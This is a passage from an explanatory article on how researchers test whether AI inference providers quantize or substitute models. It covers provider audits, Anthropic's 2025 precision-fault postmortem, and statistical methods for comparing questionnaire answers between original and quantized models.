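The test detects that two sets of replies differ but can't identify the cause. Watermarking, further training and wrong sampling settings would also make a service fail the test. Gao and colleagues observed that Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference model's. A lower temperature could explain this just as well as a change to the weights.

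A pass doesn't rule out quantization, either. Together was the only provider in the audit that disclosed quantization, and it passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.) In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent for known changes such as quantization and watermarking. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported much lower detection rates for smaller quantized models, always below 20 percent and usually close to 5 percent, the rate at which the test would flag an unchanged model. It also found large differences between instances of one model running on different software, even at a reputable provider, so false alarms are a risk too.

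Moonshot AI has encountered several of these other causes. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports inconsistent performance across the providers of its Kimi K2 models. The company's original check focused on tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the check replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

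An expanded version, which Moonshot AI released with Kimi K2.6, has six tests, including a set of mathematics problems with long answers intended to expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between the company's own service and other providers' are widespread, but that misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* identifies another cause in the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Users needed an updated template to get reliable tool calls from Kimi K2. Moonshot AI sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other providers look worse, but it has published five of the six tests for others to run.

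*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) shows how easily someone could blame quantization for a difference between providers without enough evidence. The researchers sent 1,000 support tickets to Llama 3 8B through two providers, one that documented low precision and one that documented 16 bits. With examples in the prompt, the 16-bit provider scored higher (0.409 versus 0.255) and returned fewer unreadable answers (3.3 versus 15.1 percent). Without examples, it scored lower (0.319 versus 0.378). Because both the provider and the precision changed, the researchers rightly declined to treat the comparison as a test of quantization.

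*Token Arena* (2026) is less cautious and attributes differences between services to quantization. It compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120b and scored how closely each one's output matched a reference. The thirteen labelled as 16-bit averaged 99.7, while the six sold as FP8, "Turbo" or "Fast" averaged 92.1 and did 9 points worse on a mathematics test. But OpenAI released this model with 4-bit expert weights, so the 16-bit services presumably ran those same weights unpacked into a 16-bit format. Rounded activations or some other shortcut for speed could explain the gap, and the labels don't show which.

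### Newer audits

More recent methods are designed to allow for differences between honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) compares a service with the claimed model under a range of legitimate settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services, but it tests for model substitution, not quantization. *AgentProv* (2026) found that providers' own system prompts can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, so it compares which tools a model calls.

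*Forty Questions* (2026) compares each service with other providers of the same model, so it needs no reference weights and suits models without a 16-bit original. It asked 104 services on OpenRouter 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, for a total of $7.20. However, the method identifies the service that differs from the rest, and if most providers quantized a model in the same way, that service could be the only one that hadn't.

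The choice of prompt affects whether a test can detect quantization. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a 16-bit Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion weights to its 4-bit copy. On a prompt with many plausible replies, the test flagged 42 percent of the copy's replies. On a more predictable prompt, it flagged only 6 percent, about the same as the false alarm rate. If a provider sent a tenth of its requests to the copy, an auditor using the first prompt would need about 72 requests for a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one of the copy's replies. The paper doesn't claim that less predictable prompts always work better, but a questionnaire that allows only seven letters as answers may be a poor way to find out whether a service uses a quantized model.

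*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's computation instead of its text. It uses cryptographic methods to audit a small fraction of requests, which slows the service by less than 1 percent.

### A precision fault at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three server faults and says that the company never reduces quality because of demand. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

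The remaining fault began with a numerical precision problem. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities of the next token in 16 bits, but on Google's TPU chips, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. That search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

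A fault like this can have the same effect on a single answer as quantization. In the first section's invented example, quantization changed the answer from "Generally Agree" to "Partially Agree", the second most probable option. A server that dropped the most probable token would produce the same change with the original weights. The two causes should look different over many statements, because four-bit quantization mostly changes answers where the top two options had similar probabilities, while a dropped token also changes answers where one option had nearly all the probability.

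Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bug could also make a prompt fail on one request but not on the next. Server software also keeps changing. According to vLLM (2026), its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026 alone, and a change can shift a model's outputs on one type of hardware but not on others. If a researcher gives a public service the same questionnaire in March and again in June, any difference in the answers may therefore come from a software update.

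### How to compare questionnaire answers

To find out whether quantization changes questionnaire answers, researchers should themselves run the original model and its quantized copies on the same hardware and software. They should save the exact text that each model receives, including everything the chat template adds. They also need to check that each copy works, because some downloads don't. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies non-functional quantized files in public collections.

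Masud and Shefa's results with shuffled rounding errors show that testing one quantized copy per method isn't enough. With GPTQ or AWQ, researchers can make several copies of the same model by using different samples of calibration data. Plain rounding always produces the same copy, so they would have to repeat the experiment with other models.

The researchers should present each statement in several wordings, with the answer options in both orders. For every item, they should record the chosen answer and the probabilities of all the options, since a personality type or trait score hides most changes. They also have to restart the software and rerun the original model and each quantized copy, to measure how much each one's results vary between identical runs.

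Suppose a questionnaire has 60 statements, each in five wordings and two option orders, which makes 600 answers per run. Between two runs of the original model, 18 answers change, or 3 percent. Between the original and a quantized copy, 48 change, or 8 percent. The difference is 5 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 600 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 600) = 0.013

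or 1.3 points. The difference is almost four times as large, which looks like strong evidence that quantization changed the answers.

But the ten versions of a statement are not independent. If the original model is almost undecided between two answers to "You regularly make new friends", it will probably be almost undecided about a rewording too, and the same small shift could change its answers to most of the ten versions. The 48 changed answers might come from 48 different statements or from only five, in which case the researchers have learned about only five statements.

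The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of versions of each statement, here 10, and r is the correlation between changes in versions of the same statement. If r is the same in both comparisons, the correction gives:

| Correlation r | Equivalent number of independent answers | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
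| 0 | 600 | 1.3 points | 2.4 to 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 316 | 1.8 points | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 162 | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| 1 | 60 | 4.1 points | −3.1 to 13.1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the evidence is only just significant. Adding wordings would barely help. Using 20 wordings of each statement instead of 10 would give 1,200 answers, but these would carry only as much information as 179 independent ones. The same number of answers from 120 statements with 10 wordings each would carry as much information as 324 independent ones.

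Researchers can estimate the standard error without guessing the correlation. They draw 60 statements at random from the original 60, allowing repeats and keeping all ten versions of each statement together, and recompute the difference. They repeat this thousands of times and use the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error. This method also accounts for both percentages coming from the same statements and sharing one run of the original model.

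The calculation still covers only one copy. If five GPTQ copies changed 4, 5, 8, 11 and 12 percent of the answers, the average would again be 8 percent, but anyone who tested only the first copy would find almost no effect beyond the noise floor.

A count of changed answers doesn't give their direction either, so the researchers should also report each copy's trait scores and agree bias.

Finally, the same models should do a task in which the trait would affect their behaviour, and the researchers should choose that task before they see the questionnaire results. For agreeableness, each model could reply to users who make unreasonable demands, and raters who don't know which model wrote each reply could judge how far the model gave in. If a quantized model's agreeableness score falls but it gives in just as much, quantization has changed how it fills in the questionnaire, and this task gives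 no evidence that it treats users differently.
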